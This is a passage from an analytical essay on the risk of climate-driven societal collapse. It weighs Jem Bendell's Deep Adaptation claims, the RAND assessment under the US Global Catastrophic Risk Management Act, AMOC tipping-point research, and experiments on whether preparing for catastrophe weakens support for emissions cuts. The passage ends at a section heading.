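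A grain reserve that can cover one harvest failure in thirty years may be empty if failures come every five. In the grain example, the world draws down 192 million tonnes in the first bad year. The 2026 harvest exceeds use by about 26 million tonnes, and at that rate replacing the grain would take more than seven years. In the record 2025/26 season, described in Rural Voice's *FAO Sees Global Food Markets Well Supplied in 2026 Despite El Niño*, the surplus was 91 million tonnes, which would replace it in about two years. Repeated disasters drain relief funds in the same way. The American government's disaster relief fund ran so short of money in 2023 and 2024 that officials restricted its use for several months.

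Researchers who favor preparing for catastrophe from any cause can rightly reply that warming will kill many people through sudden events, and that a country with spare grain and a tested rationing plan will handle those events better. The grain also gives farmers time to change crops. But stored food cannot stop a region from drying out or keep the sea off a delta, so countries will still need sea walls, new crops and relocation.

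Solar geoengineering, by contrast, would act on the climate itself, not on how ready people are for it. The best-known proposal is to spray reflective particles into the stratosphere. The 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had a similar effect, cooling the planet by about half a degree for a year or two. Spraying could work quickly, so some researchers regard it as a possible emergency measure. Willis and colleagues class it as experimental and list it separately from response and recovery. It would leave carbon dioxide in the air, so the oceans would keep acidifying, and it could shift rainfall. Aircraft would also have to keep replacing the particles. In 2013 Seth Baum, Timothy Maher and Jacob Haqq-Misra described a "double catastrophe", in which a war or pandemic stops the flights and the postponed warming arrives rapidly in a world already in crisis.

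### The US act of 2022 and the RAND assessment

The United States has written the all-causes approach into law. The Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, covers threats including pandemics, nuclear war, supervolcanoes and "sudden and severe changes to the climate", in the words of the U.S. Code. That wording fits a rapid shift in ocean currents better than decades of steady warming. The original bill would have created an interagency committee, according to *Senate Report 117-254*. The final version gave the work to the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), and gave the Secretary no new powers beyond coordination.

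The Act mainly requires a risk assessment and a strategy. The assessment must cover catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years, with separate estimates of likelihood and consequences where feasible. It is due within a year and then every ten years. The strategy must set out how to meet people's basic needs in a catastrophe, and officials must add it to the federal government's emergency plans. They must plan for a situation in which several layers of infrastructure have failed, state and local governments barely function, and the armed forces are too busy to help much. FEMA must test the strategy in an exercise within a year, and the Secretary must then report the results to Congress.

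Willis and colleagues, including Lempert, carried out the assessment at RAND, where Lempert developed robust decision making. It came out in 2024, after the deadline. The team judged that 2°C of warming is likely, and would be catastrophic locally or regionally but not globally. They put the probability of more than 4°C at under 1 per cent, but said warming that high could be catastrophic. They also expected climate risk to grow over the next decade.

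In *Global Existential Risks*, Roger Pielke Jr. reads the assessment as a clear rejection of the view that climate change is a catastrophic risk to health, even over a century. He is right that it did not predict a global disaster at likely levels of warming. But it also named interactions between hazards as one of four factors that drive the overall risk, and temperature alone is an incomplete guide to harm. *Moderate global warming does not rule out extreme global climate outcomes* shows that climate models disagree widely about how much more often drought would strike the breadbaskets at 2°C of warming, so the worst case at that temperature is much worse than the average one.

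RAND's summary puts less emphasis than the Act on preparing for catastrophe from any cause. It lists options separately for each hazard. Food and medical stockpiles appear under nuclear war, and for climate change it suggests scaling up existing response and recovery.

Neither the strategy for basic needs nor a report on the exercise appears to be public. FEMA began a National Level Exercise in April 2026, but Legis1 reports that the federal government has no formal system for tracking the lessons from such exercises. The agency's survival has also been in doubt. On the fourth day of his second term, President Trump called for an end to FEMA in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026), and members of Congress have proposed several reforms. Grawert and Abazajian (2026), in *Administration's Arbitrary, Unlawful Cuts to FEMA Funding and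 Staff Threaten American Communities*, argue that the administration's cuts to grants and staff exceed the president's authority and limit the agency's ability to respond to disasters. Hurricanes and floods need the same staff, so if the agency is short of people for those, it is unlikely to have many left to plan for a year without harvests.

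## How likely is climate-driven collapse?

Governments deciding whether to plan for a year without harvests, and citizens deciding whether to give up their pensions, need to know how likely collapse is, but nobody has a reliable figure. The evidence is good enough to reject Jem Bendell's claim that collapse is inevitable, but not to show that the risk is negligible.

### Bendell's claims about ice and methane

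Nicholas, Hall and Schmidt (2020), three researchers who supported Extinction Rebellion, published the most detailed criticism of Bendell's science in *The faulty science, doomism, and flawed conclusions of Deep Adaptation*. Bendell replied by annotating their essay, and he issued the second edition of *Deep Adaptation* thirteen days after the essay appeared.

On Arctic ice, Bendell relied on the Cambridge ocean physicist Peter Wadhams, who expected an ice-free summer within a few years. Wadhams calculated that losing the ice would add half as much warming as human carbon dioxide had already caused. Nicholas and colleagues took this to mean about 0.4°C of extra warming. Citing the tipping-point researcher David Armstrong McKay, they estimated that ice-free summers would add only 0.15 to 0.2°C, and that about half of this warming had already happened.

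Bendell conceded part of the point and corrected his text to say that Wadhams's figure applies to an Arctic with no ice all year round. He argued that one ice-free summer makes others more likely, until the winter ice disappears too. He also objected that he had never given a date himself, though he had repeated Wadhams's.

That date has passed, and this September's minimum was 4.60 million square kilometres, according to *Arctic sea ice minimum ties for tenth lowest* (2026), from the US National Snow and Ice Data Center (NSIDC). Scientists usually call the Arctic ice-free when less than one million remains. Thoman's *Arctic 2026 Sea Ice Minimum* (2026) reports that the typical minimum has fallen by 34 per cent since the early 1980s, with no significant trend since 2007. Bendell's second edition says that "over two thirds of the ice cover has gone", which is about twice the real loss of area,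 though the remaining ice is also thinner. The ice has not recovered, since the twenty lowest minimums on record all occurred in the past twenty years.

Later research supports the critics on Arctic summer sea ice. In *Global warming due to loss of large ice masses and Arctic summer sea ice*, Wunderling and colleagues calculated that the world would warm by 0.43°C if it lost the summer sea ice, mountain glaciers, and the Greenland and West Antarctic ice sheets. Losing the glaciers and ice sheets would take centuries to millennia. The Potsdam Institute's *Ice loss due to warming leads to warming due to ice loss* attributes about 0.2°C of the warming to the summer sea ice. Standard IPCC projections already include the sea ice's contribution, so it does not make them "redundant", as Bendell suggested it might.

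Bendell's best support comes from a 2019 study by Kristina Pistone, Ian Eisenman and Veerabhadran Ramanathan. *Loss of Arctic's Reflective Sea Ice Will Advance 2°C Guardrail 25 Years* (2019), a press release from the American advocacy group IGSD, reports their finding that losing all the remaining sea ice would have the same effect as adding a trillion tonnes of carbon dioxide, or 25 years of emissions. The extra heating would be 0.71 watts per square metre, about a third of the heating from human carbon dioxide emissions. A summary by IGSD (2019) gives a range of 0.37 to 2.2, depending on cloud. Wadhams's "half" is therefore not absurd for an Arctic with no sea ice at all, but that is much further off than an ice-free September.

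The more frightening of the two claims concerns methane, large amounts of which lie frozen under the Arctic seabed. Bendell gave weight to a 2010 warning that a sudden release could heat the planet by more than 5°C within a few years. Nicholas and colleagues replied that, according to recent reviews, a widespread release this century is unlikely, partly because microbes in the sediment and water consume much of the gas. They put methane emissions from Arctic permafrost and seabed deposits at 2 to 10 million tonnes a year, compared with about 100 million from fossil fuels.

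Bendell denied predicting a methane release. He removed some alarming real-time measurements, which he had taken from a blog that once forecast 20°C of warming by 2040, and cited published studies instead. He reasonably noted that few instruments measure methane over the Arctic Ocean. But he still compares the situation to Russian roulette with "two bullets loaded", which means a one-in-three chance of death with a six-shot revolver. Nothing he cites supports odds like that. The IPCC concluded in 2021 that seabed methane was very unlikely to have a detectable effect on the course of warming this century. Methane in the air has since risen by less than 1 per cent a year, whereas the largest release scientists have proposed would increase it twelvefold.

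The critics also accused Bendell of confusing "non-linear" with "unstoppable". They pointed out that a person's growth is non-linear, yet it stops in adulthood. Bendell called this reasonable but irrelevant to changes as massive as melting ice and rising seas. He is largely right about the sea, which will keep rising for centuries, but an unstoppable process can still be slow enough for a town to relocate.

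Another of Bendell's premises is out of date. The second edition mentions new models that projected more than 6°C of warming by 2100 on current emissions, but central projections under current policies are now below 3°C. He also cited a forecast that warming would reach 1.5°C around 2030, and that still looks right.

His broader defence was that he had based his case for collapse not only on ice and methane but also on how slowly economies and governments change. That is hard to reconcile with his letter to the journal's editor, in which he called the summary of the science "the core of the paper". The critics were also unfair to him in places. They treated a story about reactor meltdowns wiping out humanity as one he took seriously, when he was describing what other people believed. They agree with him that some form of collapse is plausible unless governments make enormous efforts to cut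 emissions, but they rightly reject the claim that it is inevitable.

### The 20 per cent chance of extinction

Bendell cites a 2017 study by Yangyang Xu and Ramanathan for two different probabilities of human extinction this century, but the study estimated neither. He writes in his second edition that two reputable climate scientists calculated a 20 per cent chance, but gives the figure as 1 in 20 in his annotations.

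Xu and Ramanathan estimated the chance of reaching certain temperatures. They called warming above 1.5°C "dangerous", above 3°C "catastrophic" and above 5°C "unknown", meaning that it might threaten human survival. For each emissions scenario, they reported the median warming and the level with a 5 per cent (1 in 20) chance of being exceeded. That figure is therefore the chance of extreme heat, which people might survive. Monroe (2017), in *New Climate Risk Classification Created to Account for Potential “Existential” Threats*, explains that the researchers put question marks after "unknown" to acknowledge that the label was subjective.

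The 20 per cent may be a slip for 1 in 20, or it could have come from a University of California article in which Murdock lists the possible extinction of nearly 20 per cent of species among the dangers.

Even the 5 per cent figure describes a world that now looks unlikely. IGSD's *Well below 2ºC* (2017) projected median warming of between 4.1 and 5.8°C by 2100 in scenarios without climate policy. With every measure Xu and Ramanathan proposed, the median fell to 1.4°C and the 5 per cent level to 2.2°C. The world's present course lies between these extremes, and the RAND assessment put the chance of more than 4°C at under 1 per cent.

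### The argument of *Climate Endgame*

In *Climate Endgame*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) make a more careful case for taking collapse seriously. (Chi Xu, an ecologist, is not the Xu of the 2017 study.) The paper argues that researchers have dangerously neglected the worst cases, but it does not predict collapse or estimate its probability. By then, the IPCC had published fourteen special reports, none of them on catastrophic climate change, and mentioned warming of at least 3°C less often than its likelihood would justify.

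They give four reasons for concern. Climate change has contributed to the fall of past societies and to mass extinctions. It could set off other disasters, such as wars and epidemics. It could weaken many systems at once, so that they fail together. And it could leave humanity less able to recover from another disaster, such as a nuclear war.

They expect most of the deaths to come from hunger, extreme weather, conflict and diseases carried by insects and other animals. They cite an estimate that the yearly chance of the four leading maize regions losing more than 10 per cent of their output rises from 7 per cent at 2°C of warming to 86 per cent at 4°C. They also calculate that two billion people could live in places with an average annual temperature above 29°C by around 2070, if emissions and population follow a medium-high path. Only 30 million do now, mostly in the Sahara and on the Gulf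 coast. Many of the places that could become this hot have fragile governments today.

The harm could spread in steps. A heatwave might ruin harvests in several countries, leading other governments to ban food exports. Prices would rise, and riots could topple a state that was already weak. Refugees and fighting could then strain its neighbours. Each step has happened somewhere before, but nobody knows how often one leads to the next. Kemp and colleagues therefore want researchers to study extreme climates, how they could cause mass death, and how fragile societies are, and to combine the results in an "integrated catastrophe assessment". One method would be to run standard disaster scenarios through models of trade and finance to see which shortages follow.

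Burgess, Pielke and Ritchie (2022), in *Catastrophic climate risks should be neither understated nor overstated*, agree that catastrophic scenarios should be studied but deny that researchers neglect them. They found that about half of the scenario mentions in recent IPCC impact reports were of the highest emissions pathways, which many researchers now consider implausible. They also object that the population and heat maps in *Climate Endgame* assume heavy coal use and no climate policy. Under a more plausible high-emissions pathway, warming would be 2.1 to 3.5°C. Economists project that this would reduce world GDP in 2100 by roughly 2 to 15 per cent, but people in most countries would still be more than twice as rich as today.

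They add that fear of catastrophe has itself done great harm. Predictions of overpopulation in the 1960s and 1970s helped bring about forced sterilisations and China's one-child policy.

In *Reply to Burgess et al*, Kemp, Xu and colleagues (2022) answer that moderate emissions could still produce high temperatures if the climate responds strongly, and that moderate temperatures could still produce disaster if societies are fragile. They name five layers of risk: emissions, the climate's response, the impacts, social fragility and human reactions. They calculate that if each layer has a 99 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe, the overall chance of catastrophe is still 5 per cent.

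The arithmetic is correct, since 0.99 to the fifth power is about 0.95, but the 99 per cent is only an illustration. At 99.9 per cent per layer, the risk falls from about 5 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that failure in any one layer is enough to cause a catastrophe. If all five layers had to fail independently, the chance at 99 per cent per layer would be one in ten billion. The true risk must lie somewhere between these two cases, because a fragile society needs some shock to break it and failures in one layer make failures in the next more likely. A single probability is hard to defend because it depends so heavily on these assumptions.

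Other researchers are similarly cautious. *Collapse, social tipping dynamics, and framing climate change* describes collapse as a "non-negligible risk" but gives no probability. It notes that warnings often treat 4°C of warming as the point where collapse becomes a serious possibility, which is above the current range of projections for 2100, though not necessarily for later centuries.

### Tipping points and the Atlantic circulation

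Tipping points could push temperatures above both sides' figures. In 2019 Timothy Lenton and colleagues warned that nine parts of the climate system showed signs of tipping. *Pessimism and Optimism in the Debate on Climate Change* quotes their view that the time left to prevent tipping "could already have shrunk towards zero". Bendell cites their warning as evidence of runaway change, but they also wrote that people might still control how fast the damage builds up, which runaway change would rule out.

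The *Global Tipping Points Report 2025*, led by the University of Exeter, concluded that warm-water coral reefs had already passed their threshold. This is a disaster for the hundreds of millions of people who depend on reefs for food or income, but dying coral does little to warm the planet. Kemp and colleagues report modelling evidence that the West Antarctic ice sheet could begin an irreversible retreat at about 2°C. The resulting sea-level rise would unfold over centuries.

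A shutdown of the Atlantic overturning circulation, or AMOC, could do more damage within a lifetime. The circulation carries warm, salty water north, where it cools, becomes dense and sinks. Warmer air and fresh meltwater make the surface water lighter, so less of it sinks. The weakened current then brings less salt, and the water becomes lighter still. If this feedback shut the circulation down, north-western Europe would cool sharply and tropical rain belts would shift. Iceland's government treats a possible shutdown as a national security risk.

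In June 2026, 61 experts from 11 countries met to establish what they agreed on about the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC). *Collapse of the Atlantic Ocean circulation* (MacGilchrist, Frajka-Williams et al., 2026) reports broad agreement that the AMOC will weaken as the planet warms. The experts disagreed about whether it has weakened since 1850 and whether realistic warming could tip it into collapse. Direct measurements go back only about twenty years, which is too short to separate the effect of human emissions from natural swings. The evidence that the circulation shut down completely in the distant past is also weaker than scientists once thought.

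The workshop's experts concluded that early-warning signals are not yet fit for real-world use and can easily produce false alarms, which matters most for forecasts that give a date. A system close to a tipping point should recover more slowly from small disturbances, so some researchers look for this slowing in temperature records. Peter and Susanne Ditlevsen used this method in 2023 to predict a collapse around mid-century, with a range of 2025 to 2095.

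Climate models do not settle the question either. In many experiments, researchers shut the Atlantic circulation down by adding unrealistic amounts of fresh water to the North Atlantic. MacGilchrist and colleagues recommend testing the circulation with rising carbon dioxide instead, because warming may weaken it by a different mechanism. In a 2025 study in *Nature*, Jonathan Baker and colleagues applied extreme warming and fresh water to 34 models. The circulation weakened in all of them, but winds over the Southern Ocean kept it going. Newer work from Utrecht University, described in SciTechDaily's *Scientists Just Found a Hidden Factor* (2026), suggests that the circulation may not fail at a fixed temperature and that the outcome could depend on how fast the world warms. If so, slower warming would reduce the risk even if the world eventually became just as hot.

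An AMOC shutdown this century is therefore possible, but nobody can say with confidence how likely it is. That possibility is a strong reason to prepare food supplies in northern Europe. Whether a shutdown would bring down European states depends on how quickly farming failed and whether those countries could still buy food elsewhere.

### The actuaries' damage figures

Actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, have produced some of the most quoted numbers on climate catastrophe. Insurers must hold enough capital to survive very bad years. In *Planetary Solvency* (2025), the Institute and Faculty of Actuaries, a British professional body, and the University of Exeter argued that governments should manage risks to the planet in the same way. They warned that the world economy could lose half its GDP between 2070 and 2090. They associated 2°C of warming by 2050 with more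 than two billion deaths, and 3°C by then with more than four billion.

The principle is sound, but the figures are much weaker than they look, because the death tolls are thresholds on a severity scale. *Climate Endgame* had defined a global catastrophe as the loss of a quarter of humanity (two billion of eight billion people), a cut-off that Kemp and colleagues call partly arbitrary. The actuaries judged that 2°C by 2050 belonged in that category, but they had no model showing how two billion people would die.

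The GDP figure originates in the 2023 paper *The Emperor's New Climate Scenarios*, which assumed that the economy would be destroyed at some high temperature, then drew an S-shaped curve from today's damage to that point. This method is useful for testing a pension fund's plans, but it is circular as a forecast because the assumed point of destruction largely determines the damage estimated at lower temperatures.

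Conventional economic estimates have the opposite fault. Most leave out tipping points, wars and mass migration, and GDP is a poor measure of what keeps people alive. Farming makes up only about 4 per cent of the world economy, so a crude model could treat the loss of all food as a 4 per cent loss. The estimates can also be sensitive to faulty data. A 2024 study in *Nature* projected that climate change could cost 62 per cent of world output by 2100 on a high emissions path. Other economists found that removing Uzbekistan, whose data were faulty, cut the figure to 23 per cent, and the study was retracted in 2025. Neither kind of estimate gives a probability of collapse.

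### What past collapses can show

Climate has helped to bring down some societies, but others have survived severe climate shocks. Many cities in the southern Maya lowlands emptied during repeated droughts in the ninth century, but Chichén Itzá, in drier country to the north, flourished at about the same time. In 536 a volcanic eruption began one of the coldest decades of the past two thousand years, and plague followed five years later, yet the Eastern Roman Empire lasted another nine centuries.

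Researchers studying collapse can easily overlook survivals like these, because they naturally start with the societies that collapsed. Suppose historians find 15 societies that fell during severe droughts. If 30 societies had suffered such droughts, the risk of collapse was 50 per cent, but if 300 had, it was 5 per cent. Nobody has a complete count of the societies that suffered them. Dagomar Degroot and colleagues argued in *Nature* in 2021 that research had focused too much on disasters and too little on how people coped.

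Past cases are better for learning what makes a society vulnerable than for judging how a modern one would fare. An unequal or divided state may fail in a drought that a neighbour survives, and historians can examine why. But modern countries can import grain, forecast storms and vaccinate their people, none of which the Maya could do. They also have different weaknesses. A Maya farmer could walk into the forest and plant maize, whereas a resident of Cairo or London depends on ports, power stations and banks. The connections between modern economies help absorb local losses, but they can also spread a large failure widely.

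The future climate also has no historical match. According to Kemp and colleagues, global temperatures last stayed more than 2°C above pre-industrial levels over 2.6 million years ago, long before anyone farmed. Whether past societies survived or collapsed is therefore limited evidence of how ours would fare at 3°C.

### When a small probability is enough

Someone can reject Bendell's claim that collapse is inevitable and still think collapse is likely enough to prepare for. The second view requires much less evidence. Preparation is worth its cost on average if the probability of collapse is greater than the cost of preparing divided by the loss that preparation would prevent in a collapse.

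The table shows how likely collapse would have to be over the next twenty years to justify each of three kinds of preparation in a hypothetical country. The country has a national income of £2 trillion a year, and a collapse would cost it ten years' income, or £20 trillion.

| Preparation | Cost over 20 years | Loss prevented in a collapse | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local emergency plans and training | £1bn | £200bn (1%) | 0.5% |
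| Grain reserves and backup power | £40bn | £2tn (10%) | 2% |
| Winding down much of the industrial economy in advance | £5tn | £10tn (50%) | 50% |

A finance minister who thinks the chance is 3 per cent should fund the first two but not the third. Quitting a career or giving up a pension is the personal equivalent of the third. Most of the milder steps people take in response to the four questions of deep adaptation, such as storing medicine or getting to know their neighbours, are closer to the first.

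Some people would put the chance far below 3 per cent. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 1,000 chance that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe within a century. Collapse must be at least as likely, because an existential catastrophe is a collapse from which humanity never recovers. But even at 1 in 1,000, the reserves could be worthwhile if they also helped in ordinary emergencies. If they saved £38 billion in droughts and power cuts over the twenty years, their net cost would fall to £2 billion and the break-even probability to 0.1 per cent.

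These results depend just as much on whether the preparation works. If the reserves prevented 1 per cent of the loss instead of 10, perhaps because looters emptied the silos, the break-even probability would rise from 2 to 20 per cent. Rupert Read's precautionary argument, that a serious chance of collapse is reason enough to prepare, is sound, but a government cannot use it to judge which preparations would survive the collapse they are meant for.

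Precaution is also a poor guide when the proposed remedy is dangerous. Ramanathan compared a 5 per cent risk of climate catastrophe to boarding a plane with a 1 in 20 chance of crashing. A passenger can stay at home with little risk, but a society that shut down its fertiliser plants as a precaution could starve. Sri Lanka's sudden ban on synthetic fertiliser in 2021, which Burgess and colleagues cite, contributed to an agricultural and economic crisis. The comparison is a better argument for steady emissions cuts, but even there, *The risk of climate ruin* points out that governments have never said what chance of missing their temperature limits they would accept.

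The argument fails if people treat the loss as infinite, because any probability above zero would then justify any expense. The same would be true of a pandemic, a nuclear war or an asteroid strike, and a government cannot spend everything on each of them. It still has to estimate, however roughly, how likely each disaster is and how much spending would help.

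## Does preparing for the worst weaken efforts to prevent it?

Preparation costs more than its budget if it makes people less willing to cut emissions. The country in the earlier example would lose £20 trillion in a collapse and could spend £40 billion on grain reserves and backup power. If preparations like these slowed the world's emissions cuts enough to raise the chance of collapse by 0.2 percentage points, the country's expected loss would grow by £40 billion, and the preparations would cost £80 billion in total, twice their budget.

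Critics of preparation make three claims. Some say that money and plans for adaptation reduce support for mitigation, and others say that talk of collapse drives people to despair. A newer complaint is that officials who plan for 3°C of warming make 3°C look acceptable. Some of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers randomly assign people different messages, so any later difference between the groups probably results from the messages. Much of the rest comes from surveys, which can show that two beliefs go together but not that one causes the other.

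### Adaptation and support for emissions cuts

The worry that adaptation weakens prevention is usually called moral hazard, a term from insurance. Insured people may take more risks because the insurer will bear part of the loss, and voters who see a flood wall built may likewise feel less need for a carbon tax. Al Gore feared something like this in 1992. Psychologists also describe an opposite effect, risk salience, in which seeing the wall reminds people that the sea is rising.

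Adaptation could reasonably weaken efforts to cut emissions somewhat, because it reduces the damage each tonne does. Suppose a tonne of carbon dioxide does £100 of damage, and good adaptation would reduce that to £80. A government that adapts well should then pay up to £80, rather than £100, to avoid emitting a tonne. But a government that currently refuses to pay more than £40 would still be doing too little, and adaptation would not justify dropping any of its existing measures.

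Most experiments have found no sign that adaptation reduces support for mitigation. Carrico, Truelove and colleagues (2015), in *Does learning about climate change adaptation change support for mitigation?*, gave people one of three versions of a news article, which presented an irrigation technology as a way to improve efficiency, lower emissions or protect against drought. Political moderates who read the drought version rated climate change a higher priority and were keener to subsidise the technology. A second experiment did not reproduce this effect, but neither experiment found that support for mitigation fell. Urban, Vačkářová and Badura (2020), in *Climate Adaptation and Climate Mitigation Do Not Undermine Each Other*, reached the same conclusion from five experiments with 4,800 people in four countries.

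In 2014, 800 Britons read short texts about either adaptation or mitigation, and the two groups' average support for emissions cuts did not differ significantly. Those who had been least worried about climate change responded better to the adaptation text, perhaps because it contained no request to cut emissions.

Greenhill, Dolšak and Prakash (2018), in *Exploring the Adaptation-mitigation Relationship*, asked 2,000 Americans about a petrol tax. People who had read about the costs of adapting were slightly more willing to support the tax than people who had read only that unchecked warming could be catastrophic. The effect grew when the costs were more specific. This is weaker evidence against moral hazard than it appears, because learning that sea walls are expensive gives people a new reason to prevent warming. The moral hazard concern is that people will support prevention less if they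 learn that sea walls work.

In *Mitigation and adaptation in agriculture*, Byfuglien, Kvakkestad and Innocenti (2025) surveyed 513 vegetable and potato farmers in Norway. Some watched a 90-second video on how cover crops, which farmers plant alongside or after the main crop, help a farm withstand climate change. Others watched a version on how cover crops reduce emissions, and a control group watched no video. Support for a national agreement to cut farm emissions was 75 per cent after the adaptation video, 66 per cent after the mitigation video and 54 per cent in the control group.

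Those percentages probably overstate the video's effect. On a seven-point scale of support, the adaptation group finished at 4.92 and the control group at 4.47, but the two groups already averaged about 4.8 and 4.5 before anyone watched anything. That starting gap could easily have arisen by chance, but it is about two-thirds as large as the final one. The video also did not change what farmers did. About 15.6 per cent of the adaptation group later applied for a cover-crop subsidy, compared with 15.4 per cent of the control group, although 49 per cent of participants had said they intended to apply.

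One experiment does lend some support to the moral hazard argument. Among 2,182 Germans, describing climate damage as close to home shifted preferences towards adaptation over mitigation. But this is a change in relative priorities, and someone can prioritise flood walls while wanting the same emissions cuts as before.

Moral hazard should be easier to find with solar geoengineering, which is meant to cool the planet without emissions cuts. Yet a Facebook experiment with about 340,000 people found little sign that mentioning geoengineering reduced support for an environmental charity. In a laboratory game, players invested more in cutting emissions when geoengineering was also an option.

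These experiments tested ordinary people, often within minutes of seeing a message, so they are a poor guide to how a finance minister will divide a budget. *Public support for climate mitigation and adaptation policies across Europe* (Sanford, Mlakar and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 27,910 people in nine countries and found support for both aims, but slightly more for specific adaptation measures than for specific mitigation ones. Support for adaptation depended mainly on whether people thought a measure would work, while support for mitigation depended most on how noticeable the costs were and how politicised the issue had become. A minister who is short of money and nervous about voters therefore has a reason to build flood defences and postpone a carbon tax, even if adaptation has not changed anyone's opinion of mitigation. In the United States, according to *Support for climate change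 adaptation over climate change mitigation*, people's preference between the two also depends on their party and on how researchers describe adaptation.

The comparison with insurance fits rich countries better than it fits voters. A country that can afford to protect itself gains less from cutting its emissions, while people elsewhere bear much of the harm those emissions cause. Survey experiments cannot test this. Britain provides limited evidence to the contrary. A single Act in 2008 covered both emissions targets and adaptation, and its emissions have roughly halved since 1990, but much of that fall came from closing coal plants, and nobody knows what Britain would have done without an adaptation programme.

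### Expecting collapse, and giving up

Critics of Jem Bendell fear that people who believe collapse is inevitable will stop trying to prevent it. Yet some of his readers joined Extinction Rebellion to demand emissions cuts. *Postapocalyptic narratives in climate activism* (de Moor, 2021) gives the fullest account of how activists keep campaigning when they fear it is too late.

The 46 interviews took place between 2017 and 2020 in Malmö, Hamburg, Antwerp, Bristol and Manchester. Most groups could keep campaigning for emissions cuts because members kept their doubts out of the meetings where they chose goals and tactics. Some Extinction Rebellion groups only discussed how bad things might get in therapeutic sessions or informal conversations.

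De Moor also spent five weeks observing a Bristol group campaigning for zero carbon by 2030. One member privately called the ten-year window for averting dangerous warming "hopelessly unrealistic". Another thought the 2030 target was necessary and was working for it despite not believing it would be met. *Deciding whether it's too late*, a study of one British climate group, describes the same gap between the strategies activists consider most realistic and the ones they pursue.

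The activists had practical reasons for avoiding the subject. Meeting time was short, emissions cuts gave them a clear task, and working with other people kept their spirits up. A Manchester activist admitted that their hope might be a delusion but thought they needed it, because "once you accept that something is too late," you stop bothering.

These interviews partly support both sides. Interviewees who privately expected the worst still campaigned, but many thought that dwelling on it would stop people from campaigning. Their concern had a precedent in the 2009 Copenhagen climate summit, which campaigners had presented as the last chance to act. Its failure demoralised the movement, which did not regain its strength until the approach to the 2015 Paris summit. The interviews probably missed people who had already left activism out of despair.

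Avoiding the subject also had a drawback, because the groups seldom discussed how to adapt, and many members saw adaptation as defeatist. The Antwerp neighbourhood of Sint-Andries was an exception. The city invited residents to help plan, and a Transition group there began replacing hard surfaces with greenery to absorb heat and floodwater.

Ordinary protesters may be more open to adaptation than organisers are. A survey of 2,344 protesters at Fridays for Future demonstrations in 13 cities in September 2019 found that 51 per cent wanted governments to give mitigation and adaptation equal priority, 45 per cent put mitigation first and 2 per cent put adaptation first. Protesters with less hope in climate policy were more likely to favour adaptation or equal priority, so having less hope did not necessarily mean giving up. Protesters less willing to accept slower economic growth or job losses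 for the environment were also more likely to favour these options, which fits the old suspicion that adaptation appeals to people who want less change.

Surveys of the general public also suggest that people who expect the worst are not especially passive. The University at Buffalo's *Study links climate anxiety to social media use* (2025) describes a survey of 1,400 US adults that distinguished climate distress, meaning general worry, from climate doom, the belief that climate change will cause social, political and economic systems to break down. People who scored high on doom were more likely to support radical action, such as sabotage, threatening company bosses or hacking fossil fuel infrastructure, but distress was not linked to such support. Neither distress nor doom was linked to support for authoritarian policies such as population control.

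Matthew Billet and colleagues studied beliefs about the end of the world from any cause. Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, reports that they asked 1,409 US adults how soon they expected the end, whether humans or a divine power would cause it, how much control they had over it, and whether it would be good or bad. Each person then judged one type of global risk, such as environmental disaster or nuclear war. Those who thought the end was near saw the risk as more severe and were more willing to support extreme measures against it, such as martial law or spending a huge share of the national budget. Those who expected a divine power to end the world were less willing to support such measures.

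Both surveys are correlational. Someone who already hates oil companies may be more likely both to believe in collapse and to excuse sabotage. Support for sabotage is also a poor substitute for support for emissions cuts, and a movement that practised sabotage could lose votes.

Climate anxiety, which is more severe than worry, is associated with action more often than with withdrawal. Wolstenholme, Steentjes and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the relationship between climate concern, climate anxiety and climate action*, combined two British surveys totalling 2,087 people. They measured anxiety by asking about symptoms such as lost sleep and poor concentration, and 14 per cent of respondents scored high. Anxious people said they were more likely to change how they ate, travelled and shopped, and to support protests.

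Other studies, also correlational, have found mixed results. Wolstenholme and colleagues cite a 32-country study that linked anxiety to greener behaviour in 25 countries but to activism in only 12. They also cite two American studies that found no link, and an Australian survey in which people who felt anxious or afraid took less collective action.

Experiments give better evidence of cause, but the effects are mostly small. Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues (2024), in *Addressing climate change with behavioral science*, tested eleven kinds of message or exercise on 59,440 people in 63 countries. Provoking negative emotions raised willingness to share climate information the most, by 12.1 per cent. Writing a letter to a member of a future generation raised support for climate policy the most, by 2.6 per cent. The researchers also offered to plant trees for participants who worked through tedious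 pages of numbers. None of the eleven increased the amount of this work people did, and several reduced it.

Stressing that time is short may achieve little. *Emphasizing urgency of climate change is insufficient to increase policy support* reports experiments with 9,911 voters in Germany and the United States, in which presenting the timing of climate change differently increased neither support for climate policy nor feelings of dread.

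Imagining a terrible future may make people more willing to act on climate change. *The Future Will Be Green, or Not at All* (Daysh, Thomas and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments, with 413 and 440 people. Some participants wrote about a future in which the world had failed to deal with climate change, and others about one in which it had succeeded. In both experiments, writing about success raised hope, and more hopeful people were more willing to join collective action. Writing about failure worked similarly through fear, but the effect was clear only in the second experiment. Because participants were randomly assigned, the experiments show that the writing task changed their feelings, but the link between those feelings and their intentions is still a correlation.

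Fear may stop helping when it becomes too strong. In 2026, British researchers analysed 418 of the UK participants in the 63-country test, who had rated how strongly they felt each of ten emotions at that moment. Support for climate policy was higher among people who felt more fear, but lower among those who felt more dread. The researchers suggest that dread is an intense fear that saps motivation. The result is fragile because it is a correlation, the emotions did not have to be about the climate, and neither fear nor dread predicted how much work people did to plant trees. Testing ten emotions against three outcomes also meant thirty tests, of which one or two would be expected to look significant by chance.

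None of these experiments tested the effect of telling people that collapse was certain. People can still try to prevent a future in which the world has failed to act, whereas Bendell wrote in his original paper that it was too late to prevent collapse. Even believing this need not lead to despair, because less warming would still mean less suffering during and after a collapse. But people who hear that collapse is inevitable could easily conclude, wrongly, that nothing matters, and the experiments so far cannot show how many would.

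### Planning for 3°C, and accepting it

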